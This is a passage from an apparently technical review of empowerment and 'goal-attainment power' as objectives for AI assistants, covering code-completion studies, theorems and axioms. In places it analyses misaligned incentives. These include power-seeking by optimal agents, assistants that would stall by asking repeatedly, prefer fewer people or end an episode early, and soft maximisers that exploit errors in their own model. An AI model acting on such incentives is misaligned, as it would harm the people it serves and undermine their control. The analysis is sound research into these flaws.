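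The bound implies that predictable text has low effective empowerment, but not that unpredictable text has high effective empowerment. For example, the wording of a comment may be hard to guess but have no effect on anything that follows. Empower stops there just as it stops before a choice of algorithm, because it measures uncertainty about the next words without measuring their effect on what comes later.

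Empower also doesn't maximise influence the way ESR does. It never estimates how much influence the programmer has after accepting a suggestion, and it is trained only to imitate the selected text. Effective empowerment justifies the choice of text, but the procedure is a rule for stopping when the running total of surprisal gets too high. That simplicity makes it practical for language models, whose possible futures are too numerous to simulate.

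### Tests with simulated programmers

Ellis and colleagues trained their assistants on an LLM's attempted solutions to 4,138 programming problems. They then asked simulated programmers, also LLMs, to solve 554 problems from the benchmark LiveCodeBench. In each of up to 50 rounds, the simulated programmer accepted or rejected a suggestion and wrote up to ten tokens of its own.

Fine-tuned baselines learned to continue the training programs for 10 tokens, 20 tokens or a random length of up to 30. Untrained baselines used the original models, with or without a cap on the length of each suggestion. The table gives the share of problems where the final program passed every test, and the share of suggestions the simulated programmer accepted.

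| Simulated programmer | Assistant model | Solved with Empower | Solved with best baseline | Accepted, Empower | Accepted, untrained with 10-token cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | Llama 3.1 8B | 17.6% | 7.0% | 67.0% | 64.9% |
| Gemma 3 27B | Qwen3 8B | 17.8% | 10.1% | 63.0% | 58.2% |
| Gemma 3 27B | Qwen3 14B | 17.0% | 10.1% | 65.9% | 53.0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Llama 3.1 8B | 28.2% | 17.0% | 31.7% | 53.7% |
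| Llama 3.3 70B | Qwen3 8B | 21.8% | 19.8% | 48.8% | 59.2% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Qwen3 14B | 24.9% | 17.4% | 45.9% | 59.7% |

Empower solved the most problems in all six combinations, although in one of them its lead (21.8% to 19.8%) is about the size of the standard error. Its advantage in acceptance rate disappeared with the Llama programmer, which accepted short suggestions from the untrained models more often. Those suggestions led to fewer correct programs, so a high acceptance rate doesn't necessarily mean better help.

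To account for effort as well as success, Ellis and colleagues gave each correct program a score of 0.999^(0.1 × tokens read + 0.5 × tokens written) and each incorrect one a score of zero. The weights reflect an assumption that writing a token takes five times as much effort as reading one. A correct program that required the programmer to read 400 suggested tokens and write 200 would score 0.999^140 = 0.87. Empower came first on this measure in every combination too.

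The abstract of the 2025 paper reports an average improvement of 192% in success rate over a fine-tuned baseline, but the detailed results imply a smaller average. Compared with the 20-token fine-tuned baseline, the average increase across the three assistant models is about 117% with the Gemma programmer and 98% with the Llama programmer. The largest increase for any single combination is 191%. The abstract of the 2026 conference version omits the 192% figure.

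None of these comparisons includes a simulated programmer working alone, so they show that Empower was better than the other assistants, but not that any of the assistants helped. The simulated programmers were also told to accept any suggestion, however minor, that made progress without introducing an error, whereas people were much more selective about what they accepted.

### Eighteen programmers

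In their study with people, Ellis and colleagues gave each of 18 participants one of two Python problems. One involved a player walking on a grid with squares of lava, and the other involved a keyboard with unusual toggle keys. Participants worked alone for 25 minutes, then spent 15 minutes on the same problem with each of two assistants. The order of the assistants was random, and neither the participants nor the researchers knew which was which.

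Both assistants used Llama 3.1 8B. One was trained with Empower, and the other was the untrained model with a cap of 20 tokens per suggestion. Ellis and colleagues chose these two because people in a pilot study tended to prefer them to the alternatives.

| Measure | Empower | Untrained, 20-token cap |
|---|---|---|
| Share of participants who would enjoy using it more | 78% | 22% |
| Share of suggestions accepted | 8.08% | 6.18% |
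| Suggestions per participant | about 208 | about 333 |
| Average characters per suggestion | 43.6 | 82.2 |
| Characters later deleted per accepted suggestion | 9.56 | 12.91 |

The 78% is 14 of the 18 people. If everyone had chosen by tossing a coin, 14 or more would have favoured Empower about 1.5% of the time, which is the reported p-value of 0.015. That counts only results in Empower's favour, and including equally lopsided results in the other direction would double it to about 3%. The preference is probably real, but with a sample this small, the share of people who would favour Empower is uncertain.

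Participants accepted Empower's suggestions at a 31% higher rate than the other assistant's (p = 0.0002), and Empower made 38% fewer suggestions. Of the 18 participants, 17 said they had to delete Empower's work less often. Eleven preferred Empower for the relevance of its suggestions, but that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.24).

These numbers also fit a simpler explanation, that people like an assistant that shows them less text. Empower showed each person about 9,100 characters and the other assistant about 27,400, based on the number of suggestions and their average length. Although Empower had a higher acceptance rate, people accepted about 17 of its suggestions on average, compared with 21 from the other assistant. They deleted fewer characters per accepted suggestion with Empower, but if the accepted suggestions were of average length, they deleted a larger share of the accepted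 text, 22% compared with 16%.

Comparing Empower with an untrained assistant that made equally short and infrequent suggestions would have separated the effect of stopping in the right place from the effect of brevity. The closest version in the simulations, which had a 10-token cap, solved fewer problems than Empower. This is some evidence that stopping in the right place matters, but the study with people didn't include that version.

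Another complication is that, after the pilot, Ellis and colleagues set the threshold η to 4 for the main study, instead of the 0.32 used in the simulations. With η = 0.32, the LLM must give the whole suggestion a probability of at least 80%, whereas with η = 4 the probability can be as low as one in sixteen. In the example above, the higher threshold extends the suggestion through `numbers.sort()`, so the assistant learns to make a choice that the lower threshold leaves to the programmer. The higher threshold would also allow a suggestion that makes three consecutive choices between two equally likely options. So although the assistant people liked was more restrained than its rival, it did more than complete obvious code.

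The study reports preferences, acceptance and deletions, but not whether people finished their programs sooner or had more influence over the result. Preference alone is weak evidence of influence. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations with the AI model Claude for signs that it might distort people's beliefs or lead them to act against their own values. Users gave higher approval ratings to the interactions where this risk was greater. People may also like coding help that takes decisions away from them, although completing code is a different activity.

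### Later estimates of influence

No independent group appears to have repeated the study with programmers, but other researchers have used the measure itself. In *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents*, Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) estimate effective empowerment from records of language models at work, including models that carry out tasks on websites. The estimates correlated with the agents' success, which makes them useful for evaluating an agent when nobody has specified its task. The correlation doesn't show that giving an agent more influence would make it succeed, since a capable agent is likely both to have more influence and to succeed more often. The estimates also measure the agents' own influence, not that of a person working with them.

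Yang and colleagues use effective empowerment directly as an assistant's objective, partly because it reflects how efficiently someone can move through an environment.

Garg and colleagues question the main practical reason for using effective empowerment, that only actual behaviour is available to learn from. Their method estimates potential empowerment from recorded transitions (a state, an action and the next state). It learns a set of skills and predicts where each would lead by linking recorded transitions, even if nobody in the records followed that skill from start to finish. It then adjusts the skills to make their predicted futures easier to tell apart. For example, if someone has walked every stretch of two trails, each on a different day, the records contain enough information to evaluate both complete routes and combinations of them.

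The estimate still depends on the records. The method penalises skills that differ greatly from recorded actions, and more data about recorded options can't show where an unrecorded one leads. Garg and colleagues used their estimates to help an artificial agent explore, and Ji and colleagues trained agents to increase their own empowerment. Neither group tested an assistant for another agent, but their methods make it more realistic to compare helping people with what they already do with protecting options they have never used.

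## Does more influence help a person reach their goals?

In Du and colleagues' grid, almost any newly opened square might have been the one the partner needed. Salge and colleagues had suggested in 2013 that the benefit might be far more general. Their AI Empowerment Hypothesis is that an agent that seeks empowerment without a specific task will behave in ways that are "beneficial for a range of goal-oriented behaviour". They offered this as a motivation for research and wrote that nobody yet had a conclusive argument for it. They had in mind an agent that raises its own empowerment, so for an assistant the hypothesis becomes that raising a partner's empowerment helps the partner reach whatever goals they have.

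The argument for this has four premises:

- The partner's goals concern the outcomes that the assistant measures.
- Those goals are spread evenly over the outcomes.
- The partner can use the influence they have.
- The horizon is long enough to include the outcomes they care about.

If all four are true, more empowerment should mean more goals reached on average. Suppose a building has 16 rooms and a person is equally likely to want any one of them. If four rooms are unlocked, the person has 2 bits of empowerment and a 25% chance of reaching the one they want. Unlocking four more raises this to 3 bits and 50%. Each extra bit doubles the chance until all the rooms are open, at 4 bits.

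These are averages over possible goals. A person who wants one of the first four rooms gains nothing when the assistant unlocks the next four.

### When the goals concern something else

Suppose a person in a motorised chair always wants to go to either the kitchen or the bathroom, and the chair has a button for each. It also has ten switches that turn coloured lights on and off, which the person doesn't care about. The assistant can power the buttons or the switches, but not both.

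With the buttons powered, the person can choose between two rooms, which is 1 bit of empowerment. (Counting the option of pressing neither button gives 1.58 bits.) With the switches powered, they can produce 2¹⁰ = 1,024 patterns of lights, which is 10 bits. An assistant that maximises empowerment therefore powers the switches, and the person's chance of reaching the room they want falls from 100% to zero.

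Ruiz-Serra and colleagues prove that such cases exist with any number of goals. In one of their examples, a person wants to enter one of four rooms within three steps. If the assistant leaves the doors working, the person can enter any room at any step, or stay out, which gives 13 possible paths, or 3.70 bits. If the assistant instead enables a board of seven switches, the person can flip one of them or wait at each step, which gives 3 × log₂ 8 = 9 bits. Adding switches or steps can make the difference arbitrarily large.

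A designer could leave the lights out of the measured outcomes, much as researchers working in Crafter counted only the inventory. But the designer would then have to know roughly what the person's goals are about.

Effective empowerment handles this example better. A person who only wants to travel never touches the switches, so their effective empowerment is zero when the assistant powers the lights. It is 1 bit when the assistant powers the buttons, if the person is equally likely to want either room. An assistant guided by effective empowerment would power the buttons, unless the person habitually played with the lights.

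### When some outcomes matter more than others

Related research studies how an agent would act if it already knew its goal and pursued it perfectly. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) examines whether highly capable AI systems would tend to seek power. It proves that, in environments with certain symmetries, keeping options open is optimal for most reward functions.

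Suppose the left-hand door in a hallway leads to one room and the right-hand door leads to two, and an agent that goes through either door can't come back. One room is worth a lot to the agent, one a little and one nothing. There are six ways to assign these values to the three rooms, and in four of them the best room is on the right. The proof by Turner and colleagues applies this kind of counting to much larger environments. If the futures available after one action include a copy of those available after another, at least as many ways of shuffling the rewards favour the first action as favour the second.

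This gives an assistant that can hold only one door open a reason to choose the one on the right. That reason is weak if the assistant knows anything about the person, because real people don't hold all the shuffled preferences equally often. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that some may be more likely than others. If the left-hand door leads to the bathroom and the right-hand door leads to two storage cupboards, an assistant that counts rooms will nearly always choose the wrong door.

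They also define an agent's power in a given state as how well it could do from there, averaged over possible reward functions. Suppose an agent can go straight to any of n outcomes and stay there, and the value of each outcome is a random number between 0 and 1. The best outcome is then worth n/(n + 1) on average.

| Reachable outcomes | Empowerment (bits) | Average value of the best outcome |
|---|---|---|
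| 1 | 0 | 0.500 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.667 |
| 4 | 2 | 0.800 |
| 16 | 4 | 0.941 |
| 1,024 | 10 | 0.999 |

The first bit of empowerment adds 0.167 and the tenth adds 0.001. In the building with 16 rooms, each bit doubled the chance of success because only one room met the person's goal. The value of an extra bit therefore depends on how particular the person is, which empowerment does not measure.

### A guarantee for unknown rewards

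In *The Geometry of Empowerment*, Ji and colleagues prove a direct link between empowerment and how well an agent can adapt to a reward it learns about later. Every state receives a random reward, drawn independently from a bell curve centred on zero. The agent finds out what the rewards are and then commits to whichever of its skills has the highest expected reward. Let J be the average of that highest expected reward. An agent with only one skill would get zero on average, so J measures how much it gains from having a choice. The theorem is

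J ≥ E / (c√(2π)), with c ≈ 0.8,

where E is the agent's empowerment in nats, the natural-logarithm version of bits (1 bit is 0.693 nats). Each bit of empowerment therefore guarantees a gain of at least about 0.34.

The true gain can be much larger than the guarantee. Ji and colleagues set the variance of each state's reward equal to the number of states. If the agent can reliably reach either of two states, the gain is 0.80 and the guarantee is 0.34. With eight states, the gain is 4.03 and the guarantee is 1.03. They found the guarantee most informative when an agent has strong control over a few distinct outcomes.

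A guaranteed minimum also doesn't show which of two situations is better. Suppose one set of controls can reliably take a person to either of two rooms, but never to a third. Another set lets them choose any of the three rooms, and takes them to the chosen room 80% of the time and to each of the others 10% of the time. The reliable controls provide 1 bit of empowerment and the unreliable ones 0.66 bits. But if the person is equally likely to want any of the three rooms, they reach the one they want 67% of the time with the reliable controls and 80% with the unreliable ones.

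Ji and colleagues make this point with a three-way control that works 77% of the time, but they use a different scale of rewards for each case. On a common scale, the two-way control does slightly better in their example. The reversal does hold on a common scale if the three-way control works 80% of the time, when its gain is about 5% higher than the two-way control's.

The guarantee applies only to worlds with a finite number of separate states, each with its own unrelated reward. In a continuous world, neighbouring states usually have similar value. For example, a robot arm that lets a person put down a cup at any of 1,024 exact spots, all within a millimetre of the same point, gives them nearly 10 bits of empowerment. But if the value of a position changes by at most 1 per metre, the best spot is worth at most 0.002 more than the worst. Ji and colleagues prove that in such a case empowerment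 can grow without limit while the benefit stays arbitrarily small.

Uneven preferences can also remove the guarantee when states are separate. A hotel guest who may choose any of 1,024 identical rooms has 10 bits of empowerment. How much they value a room may vary a great deal from night to night, but on any given night they value every room equally, so the choice is worth nothing to them. An agent that maximised empowerment would still prefer the hotel to a junction where the person cared which of three exits they took. In general, the guarantee is proportional to how much rewards vary in the direction where they vary least, so it disappears if they don't vary at all in some direction.

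Ji and colleagues call their theorem a partial answer to Salge and colleagues' hypothesis. It shows that empowerment has some value for someone whose preferences could be anything, but the people an assistant helps usually have much less varied preferences.

### Whether the person can use the influence

Some evidence suggests that people do better when they have more control. *Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation* (2014) cites studies in which people doing a control task associated low empowerment with frustration and performed better when their empowerment was high. However, this is a favourable test because the task itself is about control.

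Influence is less useful to someone who doesn't know how to use it. Heitzig and Potham (2026) object in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* that channel capacity ignores bounded rationality, the limits on how well people plan and choose. A piano gives a beginner and a concert pianist the same empowerment if both can press the same keys at the same speed, though only the pianist can play a sonata.

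The theorem in *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* does allow for mistakes. It concerns effective empowerment, the quantity that ESR maximises, and assumes a Boltzmann-rational partner, who chooses better actions more often but not always. Under its assumptions,

√E ≤ (β/e) J,

where E is the partner's effective empowerment in nats, J is their average reward on a scale from 0 to 1, β is how strongly they favour better actions, and e ≈ 2.718. There are three further assumptions:

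- Each possible reward function divides a fixed total among the states, and every division is equally likely.
- The partner can eventually reach every state.
- The discount factor γ is close enough to 1, which means a long horizon.

Rearranging the inequality gives J ≥ (e/β)√E, so effective empowerment sets a minimum for the partner's reward. For example, if β = 10, an effective empowerment of 0.04 nats guarantees an average reward of at least 0.054, and four times as much effective empowerment doubles that minimum to 0.109. The inequality doesn't set a maximum, so a partner with little effective empowerment can still do very well, like a commuter who walks home by the same route every day. It also doesn't guarantee a minimum reward based on empowerment itself, because an assistant can add options that the partner never uses.

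The published proof has a gap. It first shows that if every action is worth between 0 and 1, a partner's choice of action carries at most (β/e)² nats of information about what they want. It then tightens this limit to (βV/e)², where V is the average value of the actions they choose, but this step doesn't follow. Suppose one of ten actions, each equally likely to be the one, is worth 1 to the partner and the rest are worth nothing. With β = 1, the partner picks the right action 23% of the time, and their choice carries 0.073 nats, but the tighter limit would be 0.007. Until someone repairs this step, the theorem is better treated as a conjecture.

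The long horizon also changes what effective empowerment measures. The proof relies on the fact that, if a person can always get from anywhere to anywhere else, a single action today has almost no effect on where they will be in the distant future. The action can still help predict that future, but only because it hints at what the person wants and therefore where they will spend their time. In that limit, the theorem connects reward to how much people's actions reveal about their goals rather than how much difference those actions make.

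A person also has to know what their actions do. If someone secretly swaps the wires of the motorised chair's two buttons, the chair always goes to the room the person didn't want. As with the swapped signposts on the hiker's peak, the swap doesn't change the information, so the person still has 1 bit of empowerment.

If they notice the swap, they can press the opposite button and succeed every time. The bit of empowerment describes something they could do once they learn how. An assistant that maximises empowerment would gain nothing by correcting the labels.

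Siddharth Reddy, Sergey Levine and Anca Dragan noticed a similar problem in 2022 with keyboards and other interfaces. As Ruiz-Serra and colleagues describe it, scrambling the keys doesn't change how much information the commands carry about the results. Reddy and colleagues responded by rewarding an interface when people's commands also depend consistently on their situation. This assumes that people give more erratic commands through a confusing interface. That may well be true of someone still learning, but it is one more assumption about how the person behaves.

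### Choosing the horizon

A short horizon leaves out goals that take longer to reach. The obvious remedy is a long horizon, which the theorem about effective empowerment also requires.

But with a long horizon, most situations have similar empowerment, as in Klyubin and colleagues' maze. Turner and colleagues prove a similar result for their measure of power. If an agent can move between two states in a single step in either direction, the power of the two states differs by at most (1 − γ) times the range of possible rewards. For a very patient agent, with γ = 0.99 and rewards between 0 and 1, the difference is at most 0.01.

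An assistant can make a large difference to such a person only by preventing or causing changes that are hard to reverse, such as a broken tool or a permanently locked door. Focusing on these changes is sensible for an assistant that knows nothing about the person's goals. But the theorem about effective empowerment assumes that people can always reach every state, which excludes these changes, so it does not cover the cases where help would matter most.

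Many goals also have deadlines. A person whose bus leaves in five minutes needs to be near the stop, even if they could walk there from anywhere in town within an hour. An assistant that measures empowerment over a one-day horizon would score standing at the stop and standing a mile away almost the same. To set the horizon well, its designers need to know how soon the person wants things to happen.

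### From goals reached to influence

Ruiz-Serra and colleagues connect goals to influence in the opposite direction. They start from how often a person reaches their goals and ask how much influence the person must have had. The result is a chain of four quantities, each no larger than the next:

floor set by goal-attainment power ≤ goal revelation ≤ directed information ≤ empowerment.

Heitzig and Potham's goal-attainment power is the sum of a person's chances of reaching each goal in a set of possible goals. Goal revelation is the number of bits an observer would learn about the goal the person is pursuing by watching the resulting trajectory. If there are four equally likely goals, the observer starts with 2 bits of uncertainty, so goal revelation can't exceed 2 bits.

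The left-hand inequality uses Fano's inequality, a standard result in information theory. Suppose no trajectory satisfies more than one of the four goals, and the person reaches the one they are pursuing 80% of the time. An observer can simply guess that whatever goal the person reached was the one they wanted, and will be right at least 80% of the time. Fano's inequality limits how much uncertainty such a successful guesser can have left. For N goals and an error rate of x, the limit is

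h(x) + x log₂(N − 1),

where h(x) is the entropy of a split between x and 1 − x. The first term is the uncertainty about whether the guess is right, and the second is the uncertainty about which other goal it was if the guess is wrong. Here the limit is 0.722 + 0.2 × 1.585 = 1.039 bits. The observer began with 2 bits of uncertainty, so they must have learned at least 0.961.

| Success rate with four goals | Minimum goal revelation (bits) |
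|---|---|
| 25% | 0 |
| 50% | 0.21 |
| 80% | 0.96 |
| 100% | 2 |

The middle inequality holds because the person's goal can affect what happens only through their actions. Directed information, the measure of influence that allows for feedback, includes everything those actions contribute to the trajectory. It exceeds goal revelation when the person does things unrelated to their goal, such as taking a random detour. If the goal fully determines their actions, the two are equal. The last inequality holds because empowerment is a maximum over all possible behaviours, including the person's actual one.

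A person can't reliably reach many different goals without high empowerment. Someone whose goal is equally likely to be any of four exits, and who has only 1 bit of empowerment, can succeed at most 81% of the time. A four-way control reaches this limit if it works 81% of the time and otherwise picks one of the three wrong exits at random. Two perfectly reliable exits also provide 1 bit, but the person would succeed only 50% of the time because the other two exits are out of reach. An assistant that knows only the number of bits can't tell which of these controls the person has.

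The chain does not guarantee that high empowerment brings high goal revelation. When the assistant powers the ten light switches, empowerment is 10 bits but goal revelation is zero, because whichever room the person wants, they press a button that does nothing and the observer sees the chair stay where it is.

Goal revelation doesn't guarantee success either, as the swapped buttons show. In Ruiz-Serra and colleagues' version, each button works 90% of the time, and a failed trip looks the same whichever button the person pressed. The observer learns 1 bit from a successful trip and nothing from a failed one, so goal revelation is 0.9 bits. Swapping the buttons reduces the success rate from 90% to zero. An observer who knows about the swap still learns 0.9 bits on average, because arriving at the bathroom now means the person wanted the kitchen. The floor, however, falls from 0.53 bits to zero.

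Real goals often overlap, as when a walk to the shop provides both milk and exercise. For such cases, Ruiz-Serra and colleagues derive another minimum for goal revelation from how often people achieve the goal they are pursuing and how many of the possible goals an outcome satisfies on average. Both numbers can come from records of people using a system. With four goals, a 90% success rate and an average of 1.5 goals satisfied, goal revelation is at least 0.87 bits.

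This minimum can also be high when a system consistently fails people. With two goals, it is a full bit if every outcome satisfies the goal the person didn't want. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues recommend using it to monitor systems already in use, and warn against training a system to increase it. Monitoring also has to include the success rate, since a perfectly reversed interface could look perfect if judged by goal revelation alone.

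### How often the measures agree

Ruiz-Serra and colleagues simulated 1,000 random environments with 50 states each to see how closely the quantities track one another in ordinary cases. In each state, a person had eight actions and five possible outcomes, and each action led to the outcomes with random probabilities. Every outcome was a possible goal, and the person always chose the action most likely to achieve their goal.

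Averaged over states, empowerment was 0.585 bits, goal revelation was 0.497 bits, and the floor was 0.274 bits. The observer began with 2.32 bits of uncertainty about the person's goal, so most of that uncertainty remained. Nearly all of the remaining uncertainty came from noise, which made different actions lead to the same outcome. A small part, 0.138 bits, arose because the same action was sometimes best for two different goals.

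In these simulations, the floor ranks states in the same order as the person's average success rate. The rank correlation between empowerment and the floor was 0.58, so for two states picked from the same environment, the one with more empowerment has the higher success rate about 79% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

The measures agreed less often on which state was best. Empowerment and goal revelation ranked the same state highest, out of 50, in 57.8% of environments, and goal revelation and the floor agreed on the highest state in 41.8%. The disagreements were usually small. On average, the state with the highest floor had more goal revelation than about 96% of the states in its environment. Agreement fell as the number of actions and outcomes grew. The rank correlation between empowerment and goal revelation was 0.86 with three goals and four actions, but 0.70 with eight goals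 and twelve actions.

These environments satisfy all four premises of the original argument: the goals are the measured outcomes, each goal is equally likely, the person always makes the best choice, and nothing matters beyond the next step. Yet the state with more empowerment is the worse one about a fifth of the time. The argument therefore also needs the premise that actions have reliable results. In the building with 16 rooms, each door was either locked or open, so empowerment depended only on how many rooms the person could reach. When results are uncertain, a few dependable options can give more empowerment than a larger number of fairly dependable ones, even if the larger set would satisfy the person more often.

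## Measuring power by the goals a person could attain

An assistant could avoid that mistake by counting the goals a person can reach instead of the bits of influence they have. Heitzig and Potham define such a measure, goal-attainment power, in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*. Their assistant has a list of goals that people might pursue, and it estimates how likely the person would be to attain each one if they tried, without assuming which of them the person has.

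### From one goal to a person's power

A goal is a set of states. "Being in the kitchen", for example, covers every state in which the partner is in the kitchen, whatever else is true. The partner's capability for goal g in state s is

C(s, g) = 1 if s already satisfies g, and otherwise γ_h · E[C(s′, g)],

where s′ is the next state and γ_h is a discount factor just below 1. Capability is zero if the process ends before the partner attains the goal. With γ_h = 0.99, a 90% chance of reaching the kitchen in exactly three steps gives a capability of 0.9 × 0.99³ = 0.873. To work out the expected value, the assistant needs a model of how the partner would behave while pursuing that goal.

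Goal-attainment power combines these capabilities:

W(s) = log₂ Σ C(s, g)^ζ,

where the sum runs over the listed goals and ζ is greater than 1. Heitzig and Potham favour ζ = 2. A partner who can attain any one of k goals for certain has log₂ k bits, the same as their empowerment over k outcomes.

The two measures differ in the cases that were a problem for empowerment. In the motorised chair example, suppose the listed goals are being in the kitchen, being in the bathroom and staying put. The values below are for a single trip, without discounting.

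| Situation | Empowerment (bits) | Goal-attainment power (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| Both room buttons work | 1.58 | 1.58 |
| The ten light switches work instead | 10 | 0 |
| Someone has secretly swapped the button wires | 1.58 | 0 |

Light patterns aren't on the list, so the switches don't increase the measure. Swapping the labels lowers it because the behaviour model predicts that the partner will press the wrong button. An assistant that maximises this measure therefore has a reason to correct the labels. The assistant can also distinguish a concert pianist from a beginner at the same piano, provided its model of each is accurate.

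An exponent ζ above 1 gives more weight to goals the person can attain reliably. Someone who can choose between two certain outcomes then has more power than someone who can only choose between two coin tosses, even if the tosses involve four different goals. With ζ = 2, the sum is 2 × 1² = 2 for the first person and 4 × 0.5² = 1 for the second. With ζ = 1, both sums would be 2.

This preference can favour controls that are less likely to get the person where they want to go. With ζ = 2, controls that reliably reach two rooms have a sum of 2, while controls that reach any of three rooms 80% of the time have a sum of 3 × 0.8² = 1.92. The measure therefore ranks the two-room controls higher, as empowerment does, although someone equally likely to want any of the three rooms would succeed more often with the three-room controls. The ranking reverses only if ζ is below about 1.82. With ζ = 2,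 the measure also ranks guaranteed access to one room above a 70% chance of reaching whichever of two rooms the person wants.

Heitzig and Potham prove a general link to empowerment for a single decision by a perfectly rational person, when every outcome is a goal. With ζ = 1, goal-attainment power is at least as large as empowerment. With a larger ζ, it is at least

max over p(a) of [I(A; S′) − (ζ − 1) H(S′ | A)],

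which is empowerment with an extra penalty for noise. They conjecture a similar result for sequences of decisions.

### What the axioms settle

Heitzig and Potham derive their formulas from axioms, conditions they think a measure of power should meet. For individual power, they first require that the names of the goals don't matter, that more capability always means more power, that goals with equal capability in two situations don't affect which situation ranks higher, and that adding an unreachable goal changes nothing. Together these axioms imply that the measure is an increasing function of a sum with one term for each goal.

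Three more axioms fix the rest:

- Moving capability from a less attainable goal to a more attainable one must increase power, which makes each term curve upwards.
- Delaying every goal equally must not change how situations rank, which makes each term a power of C.
- The power a person has in two unrelated activities must add up, which requires the logarithm.

An assistant also needs a way to combine the power of different people. Empowerment concerns one agent at a time, and Yang and colleagues found that raising one person's empowerment can lower another's. Heitzig and Potham therefore combine power across people, then across time, then across possible futures.

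| What the formula covers | Formula | What the axioms leave open |
|---|---|---|
| One goal | C = γ_h · E[next C] | How to transform the expected value; they choose the simplest form |
| One person | W = log₂ Σ C^ζ | The size of ζ |
| Everyone at one moment | P = −log₂ Σ 2^(−ξW) | The size of ξ |
| One possible future | T = −log₂ Σ γ_r^t · 2^(−ηP) | Three forms; they choose one that penalises uneven power over time |
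| All possible futures | L = −log₂ E[2^(−ρT)] | Three forms; they choose one that penalises uncertainty |

The parameters ξ, η and ρ are positive, and γ_r is the assistant's own discount factor. The choices in the last two rows are value judgements. For instance, with η = 1 and no discounting, two steps at P = 2 score higher than one step at P = 1 followed by one at P = 3.

A larger ξ gives more protection to the people with the least power. Suppose two people each have one bit, enough for a single yes-or-no choice. With ξ = 1, no gain for one person can make up for taking away the other's only choice. The protection fails with three such people, because the assistant would take one person's only bit if doing so left the other two with more than two bits each.

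Aversion to inequality also does not always produce an equal split. *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (Heitzig and Potham, 2025), an earlier version of the proposal, considers a resource that gives a person m² bits of power when they receive a share m. An even split gives two people a quarter of a bit each. With ξ = 1, the assistant gives everything to one person, who gets one bit.

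The formulas also lower the score whenever a person with any finite amount of power is added, because each person adds a positive term to the sum inside P. One person with one bit of power gives P = 1, and two such people give P = 0. The model keeps the set of people fixed, but an assistant that could affect how many people exist would have a reason to prefer fewer. Heitzig and Potham expect problems of population ethics when the approach covers very large groups.

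Extra time lowers the score in the same way. With ξ = η = 1 and γ_r = 0.99, a final state in which the partner has no power contributes 1 to the sum inside T, whereas three more steps with one bit of power each contribute 1.49. A smaller sum gives a higher score, so the assistant would choose to end immediately. Designers can prevent this by modelling a disaster as a state that continues, as Heitzig and Potham do when they analyse the assistant's own destruction.

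### Why maximise only softly

The assistant doesn't always take the action with the highest score. It chooses at random, with probabilities

π(a | s) ∝ 2^(β_r · Q(s, a)),

where Q(s, a) is the long-term power, in bits, that it expects after action a. With β_r = 5, the value in the 2025 experiment, an action that is one bit better is 32 times as likely.

An assistant that fully maximised the measure would by design never disempower people, as judged by its own model of the world and its own definition of power. The announcement of Heitzig's talk at the GSAI Seminar (2025), a series on guaranteed-safe AI, puts "guaranteed" in quotation marks for this reason. The model may be wrong, and the measure probably misses some aspects of power, which the assistant might sacrifice completely for a tiny gain in the score.

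Soft maximisation helps when the errors are small. But if the assistant overrates a harmful action by three bits, it is still 2¹⁵ = 32,768 times as likely to take that action as an equally bad one that it rates correctly. Softness also causes occasional mistakes. Heitzig and Potham (2025) give an example in which some switches would destroy the world, and note that a softly maximising assistant has some chance of flipping one. A lower β_r makes the assistant less likely to exploit its own errors but more likely to act against its better judgement.

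### How many options to offer

Suppose an assistant can offer any number k of options, each of which attains a different goal. If the partner is Boltzmann-rational, their chance of picking the one they want is

e^β / (e^β + k − 1),

where β measures how reliably they choose. The sum inside the logarithm is k times this chance raised to the power ζ. Setting the derivative of its logarithm to zero gives

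1/k = ζ / (e^β + k − 1), so k = (e^β − 1) / (ζ − 1).

With β = 2 and ζ = 2, k is 6.39, and the best whole number is 6. Empowerment keeps rising as the menu grows.

| Options | Chance of picking the right one | Goal-attainment power (bits) | Empowerment (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 88% | 0.63 | 1.00 |
| 6 | 60% | 1.09 | 2.58 |
| 20 | 28% | 0.65 | 4.32 |
| 50 | 13% | −0.22 | 5.64 |

Heitzig and Potham attribute the limit to people's bounded rationality, but it also depends on the preference for reliability. With ζ = 1, a longer menu would always score higher, however error-prone the partner. A short menu may also leave out what the partner wants. If the partner is equally likely to want any of 20 things, a six-item menu gets them the right one 18% of the time, compared with 28% for the full menu.

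The result is also very sensitive to β. With ζ = 2, the best menu has two options if β = 1 and 19 if β = 3. An assistant that misjudges how well its partner chooses could therefore withhold many useful options or offer far too many.

### Asking before acting

The assistant may also ask for confirmation before it does something irreversible. Suppose the partner wants either A or B, and 10% of their responses are slips. The assistant acts after an order and a fixed number of confirmations, and starts the round again if the responses disagree. With γ_h = 0.99, the results are as follows.

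| Confirmations | Chance of the right result | Average steps | Capability for the wanted result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90.0% | 1.0 | 0.891 |
| 1 | 98.8% | 2.4 | 0.964 |
| 2 | 99.9% | 4.1 | 0.958 |

One confirmation is best, because a second adds more delay than its extra accuracy is worth. The 2025 version gave two as the best number for the same partner, but it did not discount the first round of responses. The 2026 formula also gives two if the partner is more patient, with γ_h = 0.999.

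This calculation assumes that the assistant values only the partner's present power. If it also valued their later power, it would ask more often and have a reason to stall, since the partner keeps the choice until the assistant acts. Heitzig and Potham argue that it would still obey eventually, because an order that never takes effect gives the partner no power. In their formal example, however, the assistant obeys because of its earlier commitment.

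They also write that an assistant maximising empowerment would have no reason to ask. Whether that is true depends on how its designers treat slips. If the designers count a slip as noise between the order a person intends and the result, one confirmation raises the person's empowerment from 0.53 to 0.90 bits, before discounting.

### Commitments the partner can rely on

Suppose the assistant can do task A or task B, and the partner has two buttons. If the assistant tells the partner which button triggers which task, the partner can get either one, so their empowerment and goal-attainment power are both 1 bit. If the assistant connects the buttons but doesn't tell the partner which is which, empowerment is still 1 bit. But the partner has an even chance of getting the task they want, so with ζ = 2 their goal-attainment power is log₂(2 × 0.5²) = −1 bit. If the assistant does A without asking,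 both measures are 0 bits.

The assistant therefore does best to label the buttons, but it would rather do A without being asked than leave them unlabelled. If there are many possible goals but only a few buttons, Heitzig and Potham suggest grouping the goals and giving each group its own button and plan.

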